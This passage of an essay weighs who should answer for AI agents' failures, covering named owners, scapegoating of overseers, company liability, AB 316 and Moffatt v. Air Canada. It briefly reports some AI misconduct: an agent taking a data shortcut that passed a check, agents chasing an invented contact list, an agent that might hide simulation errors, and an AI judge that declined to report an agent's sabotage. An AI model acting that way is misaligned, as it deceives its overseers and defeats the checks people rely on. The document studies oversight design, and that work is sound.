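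The framework also requires that a public body use AI only where it does not weaken the faithful execution of legislation or the long-term stability of public institutions. People must also be able to verify the system's output, even if they don't understand how the system works. For example, if a system highlights the points on which two documents disagree, an official can check them by reading the documents. Schmitz and Bryson think such checks will remain feasible as long as bureaucracies take in readable laws and produce readable results. That seems right for a refund refusal, which anyone can compare with the order. It is less convincing for an agent that negotiates a five-year supply contract, because the contract can be readable and still have bad terms whose effects take years to appear.

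Their argument is conceptual and does not test whether being named changes how officials behave. It also concerns public bodies, where the lines of accountability end with elected representatives, whereas a retailer's end with its board and shareholders. And it does not require a single named person for each agent, because several officials could share a clear line of accountability. To justify a single owner, supporters must also argue that people who share accountability will blame one another. The staged retreats and partnerships described earlier make that plausible.

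### Australia's Accountable Officer

Australia's Department of Defence has adopted rules close to what supporters want. Its *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) require an identifiable official, called the Accountable Officer, to answer for the actions, decisions and outcomes of AI-enabled functions. The officer is whoever is accountable for the capability at its current stage of life, such as a capability manager, capability sponsor or design authority.

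Suppose the department buys an agent that schedules aircraft maintenance. While the agent is being built, the Accountable Officer might be the capability sponsor, who must document and accept its risks, limitations and controls, and explain them to the next officer before handing over. When the agent enters service, a capability manager might take over, and the department must record the transfer. The sponsor remains accountable for earlier decisions, including the decision to accept the agent's risks.

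The capability manager may then delegate authority down the chain of command, again with a written record, but remains accountable. This rule is meant to counter the agency strategy, in which managers pass on blame by delegating the work. Junior officials still answer for their own contributions, so the rule does not make one person answer for everyone's mistakes.

Under the Australian Department of Defence's policy, accountability cannot pass to a technology. The rule limits what officials may claim but does not stop the public from blaming a machine. The department presents it as part of lawful use, with little further explanation. As international background, Blycha and colleagues point to principles that states adopted in 2019 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which hold that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons because accountability cannot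 move to machines. Schmitz and Bryson argue that there is nobody inside a machine to deter, a reason that applies to maintenance schedules as much as to weapons.

Naming an official can mean much less than this. Australia's 2024 policy on AI in government, which excluded Defence and the national intelligence agencies, also requires accountable officials, Brookes reported in *New govt AI use policy mandates accountability*. At the agriculture department, DAFF, one official holds the role for the whole department and is responsible for its compliance with the policy. The role has already moved from the chief digital and data officer to the chief information and security officer. Such an official can say whether the department followed its procedures, but may know very little about a particular agent.

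The Defence design places accountability closer to the work and gives the Accountable Officer one important power. The officer must ensure that an appropriate control model is in place, which means deciding, for instance, whether a person approves each action or only supervises. The officer must also ensure that users have suitable training. However, the policy does not mention a budget for this, a specific power to shut a system down, or a penalty for an officer who fails. A capability manager's rank may well provide the budget and the shutdown power, and other laws or military discipline may provide the penalty. A company that copied the title without the rank would give its accountable officer much less power.

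### Whether power follows the name

An owner who asks for controls may not get them. Suppose the retailer names the product manager instead of the sponsor. The product manager asks for a weekend engineer at $60,000 a year, and the sponsor refuses. Being accountable gives the product manager a strong reason to prevent a failure, but no more ability to do so than before.

Reviewers who know that something is wrong also need the authority to act on it. Reid and colleagues describe a case from mid-2025 in which four agents in a public experiment called the AI Village spent four days searching for a contact list that one of them had invented. People repeatedly told the agents that the list did not exist, but the search ended only when a human stepped in. Reid and colleagues therefore want reviewers to have the authority to stop an agent, revoke its access to tools, roll back planned actions or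 switch to manual work.

Supporters' simplest answer for the product manager is to name someone who already has the power, which at the retailer means the sponsor. Another is that requiring an owner's signature gives the owner leverage. If the agent cannot launch without an owner, the product manager can refuse to sign until the company pays for the engineer. That works only if the company can't find someone more junior, or more ambitious, who will sign without asking. The leverage depends on who is eligible to be an owner, so a law would have to define eligibility carefully.

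A refused request also creates a record, and the person who refused it may have to answer for the refusal. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2026 judgment on Star Entertainment, an Australian casino company, in which the court held that two senior executives had breached their duty of care, partly by failing to inform the board of risks or escalate them properly. The court dismissed the claims against the non-executive directors. The judgment suggests that courts may distinguish between people who pass on a warning and people who withhold one, although the case did not concern a failure by an AI agent. This distinction might reassure the product manager, but the engineer would have served the customers better.

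Naming an owner who has no power is therefore a mistake under the supporters' own theory. Schmitz and Bryson's two conditions rule out such a person as plainly as they rule out the machine. The theory justifies naming someone who can already decide, but not naming someone in the hope that they will gain power later.

### How many agents one person can answer for

The sponsor may have the power to control an agent but not the time. A sponsor with 40 agents, each taking 500 actions a day, would need about 167 hours a day to check every action at 30 seconds each. Checking one in a hundred would take an hour and 40 minutes, which is feasible, but would leave 19,800 actions a day unchecked.

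Blycha and colleagues accept that agents exceed the span of control of the people legally responsible for them. They propose that the responsible person exercise judgment in advance by approving rules that software applies to each action before it happens. The software would allow or refuse most actions and send the unclear ones to a person. They compare the responsible person to an investor who sets the prices at which to buy and sell shares. The investor doesn't watch each trade but can fairly be said to have made it. In Australian Defence, their design would record the Accountable Officer's authority in a digital instrument. Each delegation would narrow that authority and leave the officer's name at the top.

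This is a good answer for decisions the owner can foresee, but Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that it is weaker for the rest. For example, an agent that runs an online shop could stay within a spending limit and trade only with approved partners while misleading customers about prices. Blycha and colleagues propose a second automated check that would compare the agent's conduct with a standard written in ordinary language and send doubtful cases to the owner. If too many cases arrived, the system would narrow what the agent may do or require another approver. Every approval would carry a person's name so that a careless one could be traced.

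However, the design makes approvals traceable without ensuring that the people who give them judge carefully. Blycha and colleagues are also promoting their own architecture and list empirical validation among its open questions.

A simpler answer is to limit the load. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload that a reviewer can sustain, then slowing the system, pausing less important agents or adding reviewers when the work exceeds it. They also recommend putting known errors in the queue to test whether reviewers catch them. Organizations could similarly limit how many agents one person owns. This would make agents more expensive, but supporters of naming one accountable person should be willing to accept that, because when nobody has time to answer for an agent, its apparent savings come partly from leaving that work undone.

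Supporters can also point out that managers have long answered for hundreds of employees without watching them all. This comparison supports their case, but employees tend to make different mistakes, whereas 40 agents built from one specification can all make the same mistake on the same night. Agents can also cause harm through a series of exchanges even when each agent acts reasonably. Reid and colleagues suggest assigning accountability to roles in advance, including the owner of the whole system, so that it does not depend on finding one decisive mistake. Within a single company, that owner can have authority over every agent involved. If the retailer's agent and a supplier's agent cause harm together, each company can name an owner, but neither owner can stop the other company's agent.

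## The case that a named owner becomes a scapegoat

Critics of a named-owner rule expect the name to matter mostly after something has gone wrong. On Monday morning the retailer would have thousands of angry customers and several plausible causes to investigate, and its register would list one person as the owner. Blaming that person would be much faster than finding out what the vendor's update had changed.

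Most of the evidence for this view concerns people who operate automated systems, such as pilots and control-room staff. A named owner could be far more senior, so critics also need a reason to think that owners would be made scapegoats in the same way.

### The operators at Three Mile Island

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares these operators to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person absorbs the blame for an accident and so protects the technology's reputation. One of Elish's two main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania.

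At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. The automation responded as its designers intended, shutting down the reactor and starting backup pumps within seconds. A relief valve opened to release pressure but then jammed open, and cooling water drained away. The backup pumps did not help at first because someone had left valves on their pipes closed after a test two days earlier.

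The operators in the control room faced a mass of alarms, and no instrument directly showed the level of the cooling water. They had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing, so they overrode the automation and shut off the remaining pumps. The reactor lacked adequate cooling for more than 16 hours, and over a third of its uranium core melted. The operators had the right to override the automation and a control that worked, but they acted on wrong information and made the accident worse.

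Two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant but also wrote that without "human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish accepts that the operators made serious mistakes but objects that the focus on them left out people who had more control. Managers had known about the clogging for weeks and chose not to shut the reactor down, and the designers had built a control room that did not show the water level.

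In Elish's account, a moral crumple zone is more than a scapegoat because a system's structure can push blame onto the operator without anyone intending it. American regulations, for example, make the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft and the final authority over its operation, even though the autopilot does most of the flying. Under the certification standards, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, only the pilot can officially have failed.

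That is roughly what happened after the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving control to pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring it. They misunderstood what the plane was doing, and it hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on that plane. American news coverage concentrated on the pilots.

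The rule about pilots should worry supporters of a named owner because, like their proposal, it identifies one person in advance and gives that person final authority.

Elish chose two famous accidents that fit the pattern, so we can't infer from them how common it is. Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses in the mid-1980s after technicians entered commands too quickly. Investigators and the press blamed the software. Elish suggests that the technicians escaped blame partly because the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. The technicians also had no sign of the malfunction except patients' reports of pain.

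If Elish is right, people should be quicker to blame a human for a sudden, public failure than for one that emerges slowly. The refund agent's weekend failure was sudden and public, and the reviewer had looked at 40 of the wrong refusals. If the agent had instead underpaid every customer by a few cents for two years, and an auditor had found the error, people would be more likely to blame the vendor.

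### How an oversight policy can fail twice

Governments keep adopting human review as a safeguard. Spatola (2026) observes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that human review is becoming the default in American rules on public-sector AI.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that they have two flaws. First, people are mostly unable to provide the required oversight, partly because they tend to defer to the system. Second, the policies make a faulty algorithm look safe enough to adopt. An agency can then use a tool it might otherwise have struggled to justify and, if the tool causes harm, blame the front-line worker who was supposed to catch the error.

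In one of Green's examples, Detroit police wrongly arrested a man after facial recognition software matched him to a suspect. The police chief blamed poor detective work. The detectives had done too little to check the match, but blaming them drew attention away from the decision to use the software.

Human review can help. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes a Michigan system called MIDAS that accused people of unemployment fraud. An audit found that 93 percent of the accusations the system made on its own were wrong, compared with 44 percent of those a person reviewed. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, but the reviewers probably prevented some false accusations. They also gave human approval to a process that was still wrong almost half the time.

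Green's second argument, which does not depend entirely on the first, is that even effective oversight would make leaders less accountable, because people would focus on how well the overseer performed rather than on whether the agency should have used the algorithm.

A register of owners could reassure people in the same way. Suppose the retailer's board is nervous about letting an agent refuse refunds without approval, but approves the launch after the sponsor says that every agent has an accountable owner. If the owner can't prevent wrong refusals, the rule requiring an owner has made them more likely, because the board might otherwise have insisted on a smaller trial.

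### What the person is there to do

Policymakers who require a human in the loop, meaning a person involved in a particular automated decision, rarely specify what that person is for. Crootof and colleagues list nine possible roles. The person may correct errors, take over when the system breaks down, give reasons for its decisions, or spare people the indignity of having a machine judge them. The person may also be there to be accountable, to show that something has been done, to slow the system down, to preserve a human job, or to help people deal with the system.

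These jobs require different resources. The night-shift reviewer, who has a target of 60 claims an hour, doesn't have time to correct many errors or to give customers good reasons. But a rushed and badly informed reviewer can take the blame, or serve as proof that something has been done, as well as anyone else. If a law requires a person but doesn't specify which of these jobs they must do, a company that wants to save money will tend to provide someone who can do only the last two.

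Crootof and colleagues write that the human is sometimes there to be the "fall guy" for an organization or a developer. They borrow the term "liability sponge" from Elish and Tim Hwang for someone who absorbs legal and moral liability and may have no real ability to affect the outcome. They also write that American judges regularly attribute liability for accidents involving robots to a human in the loop, even though people further removed from the accident designed, bought or deployed the machine.

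One recommendation is that policymakers state which job they want a named owner to do. A rule that requires only a name on a register makes the owner accountable but assigns no other job, so a company could comply without giving the owner the means to correct any errors.

### The seconds available for each decision

Suppose a reviewer has to approve or reject 300 proposals from an AI agent in an eight-hour day. Without breaks, the reviewer has 96 seconds for each proposal. If half the day goes to other work, such as answering customers' calls, that falls to 48 seconds.

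For a simple refund, 96 seconds may well be enough to compare the claim with the order, but some claims take much longer. If 15 of the 300 need ten minutes each, they take two and a half hours. That leaves about 69 seconds for each of the other 285 if the reviewer has the whole day, and about 19 seconds if the reviewer has half of it.

Neither schedule leaves time to check how the agent reached its proposals. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) discusses a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it which two American cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a log of 7,230 words. Reading it at 240 words a minute would take half an hour, so a reviewer who did nothing else all day could read about 16 such logs out of 300. Most refund decisions would produce shorter logs,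 and a good summary would help, but the reviewer would have to trust whoever or whatever wrote it.

Real reviewers face similar pressure. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green as saying that human overseers "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review. The manager who sets the number of cases largely decides how carefully anyone can check them, but the approvals carry the reviewer's name. A named owner would not normally review the proposals, but would still answer for errors that a rushed reviewer missed.

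### What would make it fair to hold an overseer responsible

Crootof and colleagues think a human in the loop might legitimately be responsible for a decision if that person had the power, information, judgment and time to make it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) similarly recommends that the law assign responsibility according to how an organization has set up the human's role, because oversight often fails for reasons outside the human's control.

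According to Passi and Singh, someone overseeing an AI agent has to know what the agent can do and how it tends to fail, observe its steps as well as its final output, control its tools and permissions, and intervene in time. Intervening depends on the other three, and a pause button is of little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. Passi and Singh found that the companies that build agents tend to concentrate on intervention, partly because adding a confirmation prompt is easier than giving users a clear account of what an agent has done.

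Their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory shows how an agent's output can mislead even an expert. Researchers there asked an agent to compare fruit flies' speed with a light on and off. The agent was supposed to average the data for each fly, then average those results across the group. Instead, it used one fly's data to represent all of them. By chance, that fly was close enough to the group average for the answer to pass the laboratory's check. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had done the work.

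These researchers were experts deliberately testing agents. A reviewer with 96 seconds and only the final numbers would almost certainly have approved the result. It would be hard to blame that reviewer, or an owner who had no way to learn that the agent took such shortcuts.

Nobody at the retailer has everything that a fair overseer needs. The reviewer cannot pause the agent, the product manager cannot pay for weekend cover, and the sponsor received no alert that anything was wrong. Naming any one of them on the register would leave the other gaps in place.

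In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) offer a way to hold owners responsible without expecting them to watch every action. They argue that checking each action would defeat the purpose of using an agent, while checking only overall patterns can reveal a harm too late. Like Blycha and colleagues, they therefore want the overseer to exercise judgment in advance. Their overseer would set the agent's purposes and limits, the considerations it must weigh and when it must ask for help, then inspect what the agent did and revise those instructions.

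In one example, an agent that handles a research leader's email forwards an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person. The leader could not have been expected to read that message before it went out. The fair questions are whether the instructions protected confidentiality well enough and whether the leader checked the agent's work as often as the risk required.

Baum and colleagues also separate whether a person must answer for a harm from whether they deserve blame for it. They use "answering" more narrowly than usual, to mean explaining and justifying how one set up and supervised the agent. A person owes this explanation even if they did nothing wrong, because they had an opportunity to take precautions.

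Separating the duty to explain from fault is an attractive way to treat a named owner. The sponsor would have to explain why the agent could refuse 3,000 claims before anyone looked, but people wouldn't assume that the sponsor had been careless. However, an angry board could still blame whoever gives the explanation. A named-owner rule would have to build the distinction into its penalties, for example by requiring every owner to explain but punishing only those who neglected precautions they could have taken.

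The approach also requires the deployer to assign a competent overseer and the provider to supply a system that someone can oversee. The overseer must be able to compare the agent's records with its instructions, and changes to those instructions must take effect reliably. Baum and colleagues conclude that an organization should postpone using a high-risk agent that cannot meet these conditions. They leave open whether current systems can meet them.

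### Owners with power, and who appoints them

Supporters of a named-owner rule can reply that the people blamed in these cases had too little power to count as owners. The operators at Three Mile Island did not design the control room, and the night-shift reviewer did not buy the agent. An owner with real power would be someone like the plant manager who knew about the clogging and kept the reactor running. Elish and Green both object that blame falls on front-line workers instead of the people in charge. Their objection is, if anything, a reason to put one of the people in charge on the register.

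This reply is right as far as it goes. The objection to scapegoating is that it makes people answer for things they could not have prevented. That objection does not excuse an executive who had the information, time and authority to prevent a harm and did nothing.

Critics reply that the organization decides which kind of owner it appoints. The incentive meant to make an owner careful also gives powerful people a reason to avoid becoming one. In the earlier example, being named made the sponsor four times as likely to take the blame for a failure, which raised the expected loss from $4,000 to $16,000. Staying off the register is therefore worth $12,000 to the sponsor, who is also the person best placed to suggest the product manager as owner.

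The product manager may accept because refusing would look timid, or because the title sounds like a promotion. The sponsor can sincerely believe that the product manager is the better choice, since he or she does know more about the agent. In laboratory experiments, blame can shift even to an intermediary who had no power to produce a fair outcome. The appointment may therefore protect the sponsor even if everyone knows who controls the budget.

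An organization can also weaken an owner after appointing them. It might double the number of agents, move two of the reviewers to another team, or accept a new vendor contract that restricts access to the logs. Each decision could have a good business reason, and the same person would still be listed on the register as the owner.

Even a powerful owner may not control the part that fails. Crootof and colleagues describe the collision of the destroyer USS *John McCain* with another ship in August 2017, which killed ten sailors. A new navigation system had been making errors, so the captain used it in manual mode, unaware that this removed some safeguards. Sailors then transferred steering control between stations without realizing it, because the type on the display showing which station had control was too small for them to notice.

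The Navy charged the captain with homicide, and he later pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. The Navy also committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the navigation system on its destroyers. Few company managers will have as much authority over their work as a captain has over a ship, but this captain had no authority over the system's design. The owner of a purchased AI agent will usually have no authority over the design of the model inside it either.

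The rejoinder assumes that organizations can appoint whomever they like, and that the people at the top will use this freedom to protect themselves. But some executives will want to be named as the owner of a successful agent, and a law could restrict who is eligible. If such a law existed, the critics' prediction would be fairly easy to check. They would expect owners to be junior to the people who approved the agents, and to have rarely delayed a launch or shut an agent down. If most owners were the executives who had approved the agents, and some had used their authority to stop them, the critics would be wrong about how organizations choose owners.

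Green would require a government agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that people can oversee it as proposed. The public would then review that justification before the agency could go ahead. A retailer has no voters to consult, but its board could ask for similar evidence. Reid and colleagues recommend planting known errors in the reviewer's queue, which would provide some. If the reviewer caught only four of 30 wrong refusals at the planned speed, the board would know before the launch that the owner would answer for errors that nobody was likely to stop.

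## The case for holding the organization liable

A third view is that the law should make the retailer, or the vendor that built the refund agent, pay for the harm and stay out of the company's internal arrangements. Supporters and critics of a named-owner rule both assume instead that the law should address who inside the retailer answers for the agent. Under company liability, the retailer and the vendor could each appoint a named owner, share the job among several people or do without one. This approach treats the organization as a whole as responsible, which is one of the four ways of assigning responsibility that Bovens described. Customers would not have to find out which employee made the mistake.

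### Why a company that pays might choose well

The economic argument is that a company knows much more than a legislature about where its agent goes wrong and who could catch the errors. If the company has to pay for those errors, it has a reason to use that knowledge, and it should put override authority wherever that prevents the most harm for the money.

Suppose the retailer has one such weekend a year, and each of the 3,000 wrong refusals costs the customer $40 on top of the refund, in overdraft fees and hours on the phone. The harm comes to $120,000 a year. A weekend engineer who could shut the agent off would cost $60,000 and prevent 80 percent of the harm, or $96,000, for a net gain of $36,000. Letting the night-shift reviewer pause the agent would cost $15,000, including training and the occasional mistaken pause, and prevent 60 percent, or $72,000, for a net gain of $57,000. If the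 reviewer can already pause the agent, only $48,000 of harm remains, so adding the engineer would cost more than it saved.

A retailer that had to cover the whole $120,000 would therefore give the authority to the reviewer, the most junior person involved. A rule requiring a senior owner would not have led it to that choice. If customers bore the $120,000, the retailer would have no financial reason to pay for either safeguard.

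Lawyers make a similar argument about care in general. The California Senate Judiciary Committee, in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), wrote that the risk of liability makes people act reasonably toward those they might harm, while immunity discourages careful planning.

The economic argument fits strict liability better than negligence, but much of the law that now applies to AI agents is negligence law. Under negligence, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, so a court has to decide what reasonable care would have been. The company therefore loses some of the choice that the economic argument leaves to it. Under strict liability, the company pays however careful it was, which also gives it a reason to consider whether it should use the agent at all.

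Which company pays also matters. The vendor could perhaps have tested its model update on old refund claims for $2,000, while the retailer did not know what the update would change. If only the retailer is liable, it can ask the vendor to agree to run such tests, but a large vendor may refuse to change its standard terms. This is a reason to let customers sue either company, or to let the retailer recover some of what it pays from the vendor.

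### Employees, electronic agents and AB 316

Under the rule of vicarious liability, courts have long held employers liable for torts (wrongs for which a court can award damages) that employees commit "while acting within the scope of their employment." The quotation is from Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*; the Restatement is a summary of American common law that judges often follow. If the night-shift reviewer's carelessness amounted to a tort, a customer could sue the retailer even if its managers had done nothing wrong. The customer could sue the reviewer too, but Open Casebook notes that injured people often prefer to sue the company, partly because workers have less money and may win a jury's sympathy.

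An AI agent isn't an employee, and since it isn't a legal person either, it cannot commit a tort. The law firm Baker McKenzie nevertheless expects courts generally to hold the people and companies behind an agent responsible. It thinks agency law will raise practical questions, such as what permissions and credentials the company gave the agent and how it presented the agent's authority to customers. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) advises against applying agency law directly to software. The paper uses agency law as a list of harms to avoid, which engineers can prevent partly by restricting the interfaces an AI agent uses to reach other systems.

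Under the U.S. *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act* (E-SIGN, 2000), a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an "electronic agent" helped to form it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound." That person can be a corporation. The definition of an electronic agent in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* covers programs that act independently, wholly or partly "without review or action by an individual" at the time of the action. The definition is more than 25 years old but seems to fit an AI agent that settles claims overnight.

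So if the refund agent promises a customer $150, the retailer can't get out of the promise merely because no employee saw it. The retailer could still argue that the promise was not attributable to it, for instance because the customer tricked the agent into offering far more than the order was worth. E-SIGN leaves that dispute to other law.

California has dealt with harm more broadly through AB 316, which its governor signed in October 2025 and which took effect the following January. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue as a defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, called it "a simple but powerful guardrail" in her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*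 (2025).

AB 316 is simple, but how much power it has is less clear, because the California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had successfully used the defense it bars. Plaintiffs must still prove every part of their case. Defendants can still present evidence about whether their conduct led to the harm (causation), whether they could have expected it (foreseeability) and how much of the blame belongs to others (comparative fault). TechNet, an industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce had worried that courts might read the bill as excluding any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The Senate then amended it to clarify which defenses and evidence remained available, according to the California Legislature's *AB 316*.

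Under California's AB 316, the retailer could not defend itself in court by saying that the agent had acted on its own. But it could still argue that the vendor's update caused the refusals, that nobody could have foreseen this, and that the vendor was mostly at fault. The vendor could argue much the same about the reworded returns policy. Letting the companies blame each other is useful when the vendor really was at fault, since the loss then falls on the company that could have tested the update. But a customer with $40 of overdraft fees has to wait while they argue. The law also governs only what defendants argue in court, so the retailer can still blame machine error in its public statements.

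### What happened at Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. On November 11, 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. According to the chatbot, people who had already traveled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket date. But the answer linked to a page where the airline stated that it did not accept such requests after the trip.

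Moffatt bought full-price flights in both directions and applied for the reduced fare on November 17. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Air Canada still did not refund the difference, and Moffatt took the case to the tribunal without a lawyer.

Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives," including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission." The California Senate committee's analysis of AB 316 quoted a news report that attributed the phrase "a separate legal entity" to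 the airline, but the phrase was Rivers's interpretation of the airline's argument.

Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on it. The airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Rivers ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees, a total of C$812.02.

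This was a small-claims decision, so other courts need not follow it, and it concerned wrong information rather than an agent that moved money or changed records. Its reasoning is still hard to fault, but the award gave the airline little incentive to prevent such errors. If the chatbot had given the right answer, Moffatt might have obtained the reduced fare before flying, and the airline would have earned about the same as it did after paying the damages. The error cost the airline an extra C$161.14 and some staff time. Few airlines would hire someone to check a chatbot to avoid that expense, although the bad publicity probably cost much more.

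### How a company can still avoid the cost

Air Canada also relied on its contract with passengers. Rivers rejected this defense because the airline had described the relevant terms without producing them, so the ruling doesn't settle whether they would have protected it. A better-prepared company will produce its contract, and the retailer's might include the tick-box about automated mistakes. Consumer law in many places limits such terms. A vendor usually has more freedom to include them in a contract with another business, so the retailer might have to pay for errors inside a model it cannot inspect.

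A company can also put the agent in a subsidiary that has very little money. If the retailer's refund subsidiary owns only $10,000, customers who suffer $120,000 of harm can normally collect at most $10,000. A pause button that prevents 60 percent of such failures then saves the subsidiary at most $6,000 a year and costs $15,000, so the retailer has no financial reason to pay for it. Courts can sometimes make a company's owners pay its debts ("piercing the corporate veil"), for example when the owners gave it too little money to operate responsibly.

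A bill in the Missouri House of Representatives originally tried to deal with this for AI by letting courts pursue parent companies that intentionally underfunded an AI subsidiary to avoid paying damages. A later committee version, the *AI Nonsentience and Responsibility Act*, omits that clause. It would void any attempt to blame an AI system alone, but it would also count following an official risk-management framework as proper oversight, and would shield companies that did so from punitive damages even if they had been negligent. That would encourage companies to use a policy strategy, because they could point to the framework instead of defending their decisions. BillTrack50 (2026) listed the bill as in committee on March 30.

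A bill in the Ohio Legislature would protect parent companies unless the injured person showed that someone had underfunded the subsidiary on purpose or used the corporate structure to hide or deflect liability. Intent is hard to prove because a subsidiary with little money looks much like any new business.

Many companies won't need a subsidiary, because most customers don't sue. Moffatt's case took 15 months from the first application to the ruling. If one wronged customer in 50 persists, the retailer expects to pay $2,400 a year for $120,000 of harm, and neither the engineer nor the pause button is worth paying for. Group lawsuits and fines can make up the difference, but if a regulator notices one bad weekend in ten, the fine must be about $1.2 million before the retailer expects to lose as much as its customers do. The economic argument relies on companies treating fines as a cost, which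 is acceptable in principle but becomes a problem when the fines are too small.

### Paying the customers and dismissing the reviewer

Even if the retailer pays in full, it can dismiss the night-shift reviewer the next day. Vicarious liability lets customers collect from the company but does not protect the employee. The next reviewer will have the same target of 60 claims an hour and still no pause button.

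This would be foolish if the retailer were one person, since the next failure would cost it another $120,000. But the sponsor who decides who gets override authority is not spending their own money. Giving the reviewer a pause button would save the company $57,000 a year, but to the sponsor it might mean an embarrassing interruption to a successful project and an admission that the agent had needed a pause button from the start. Dismissing the reviewer does the sponsor almost no harm and suggests to the board that someone has dealt with the problem. The German managers who admitted passing over the best option for their organization made this sort of choice.

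Supporters of company liability can answer that a board losing money has good reason to investigate. It can take the loss out of the sponsor's bonus or choose to appoint a named owner. This answer is fair when the loss is big enough for the board to notice. A large retailer's board will probably never discuss a $120,000 loss, and the sponsor may be among the people who prepare its reports. Company liability therefore seems most likely to put override authority in the right place where a single failure is expensive, or where the owners of the business also run it.

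### What stops the agent at the time

Liability also comes after the fact. DeBardeleben (2026) argues in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* that corporate liability is necessary but does not provide accountability at the moment an agent acts. Like Schmitz and Bryson, DeBardeleben starts from the premise that an AI agent has nothing to lose, so the company's liability affects its behavior only through the choices people have made about its tools, permissions and supervision.

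DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives the example of an agent assigned to rescue a failing physics simulation. The agent could make the job finish by loosening the tolerance for numerical error or dropping a diagnostic check, but either change would hide evidence that the scientists need. A scientist who did this knowingly would be taking a personal risk. The laboratory might later have to answer for what the agent did, but that possibility does not itself stop the agent from taking the shortcut.

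DeBardeleben would separate the process that proposes an action from those that approve and audit it. One component drafts the change, and another reviews it alongside the diagnostic evidence. A gate holds sensitive actions for further approval, and the component that carries them out has limited permissions. Later, an auditor looks for patterns across many decisions, such as an agent gradually gaining access to more systems. The checks have to be independent. DeBardeleben cites simulations by the AI company Anthropic in which an AI judge declined to report an agent that had sabotaged a training run, because the judge shared the agent's objection to the run.

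A supporter of company liability can accept almost all of this. A company facing the full cost of its agent's mistakes ought to adopt these controls, and DeBardeleben agrees that liability can improve the care companies take. The disagreement is about whether companies would adopt the controls before the first accident. The ways of avoiding the cost suggest that many would not, though DeBardeleben argues from examples and does not compare companies with and without such controls. The retailer would still have to decide who may refuse an action at the gate.

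### Making the agent itself liable

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, start from a similar gap and propose giving AI agents something to lose. They ask readers to imagine that a Walmart employee goes on a killing spree and the law can hold only Walmart liable. The company often could not have known what the employee intended, but the employee could have chosen not to kill. Arbel and colleagues expect AI agents similarly to pursue goals that their owners cannot fully see.

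AI agents are hard to penalize because they can copy themselves, start sub-agents and disappear, which makes them hard to tell apart. Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity. Thin identity connects each action to the human behind it, and could also help with ordinary compliance. Thick identity identifies a lasting agent with consistent goals, which a penalty could influence.

Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation," or A-corp, which people would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. An AI manager would hold a master digital key and could issue narrower permissions to other agents, for example to spend up to $100. Every official action would carry the A-corp's certificate, so the A-corp could not avoid liability by claiming that one of these agents had exceeded its authority. Because AI systems need money and computing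 power to achieve almost any goal, they expect the manager to avoid lawsuits that would use up those resources.

An A-corp would turn the argument that Rivers found remarkable into law. The agent would belong to a separate legal entity, and its owners would normally risk only what they had invested. Arbel and colleagues defend this limit by arguing that making an owner pay for a harm they could not have prevented deters nobody. They add that courts could still pierce the corporate veil and hold owners personally liable, and they would accept unlimited liability if experience showed it was needed. But an owner who cannot prevent a particular mistake can still decide whether to use an agent, how much work to give it and how much money to put behind it. Limited liability weakens the incentive to make those decisions carefully, and risks making thinly funded subsidiaries the standard way to run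 agents.

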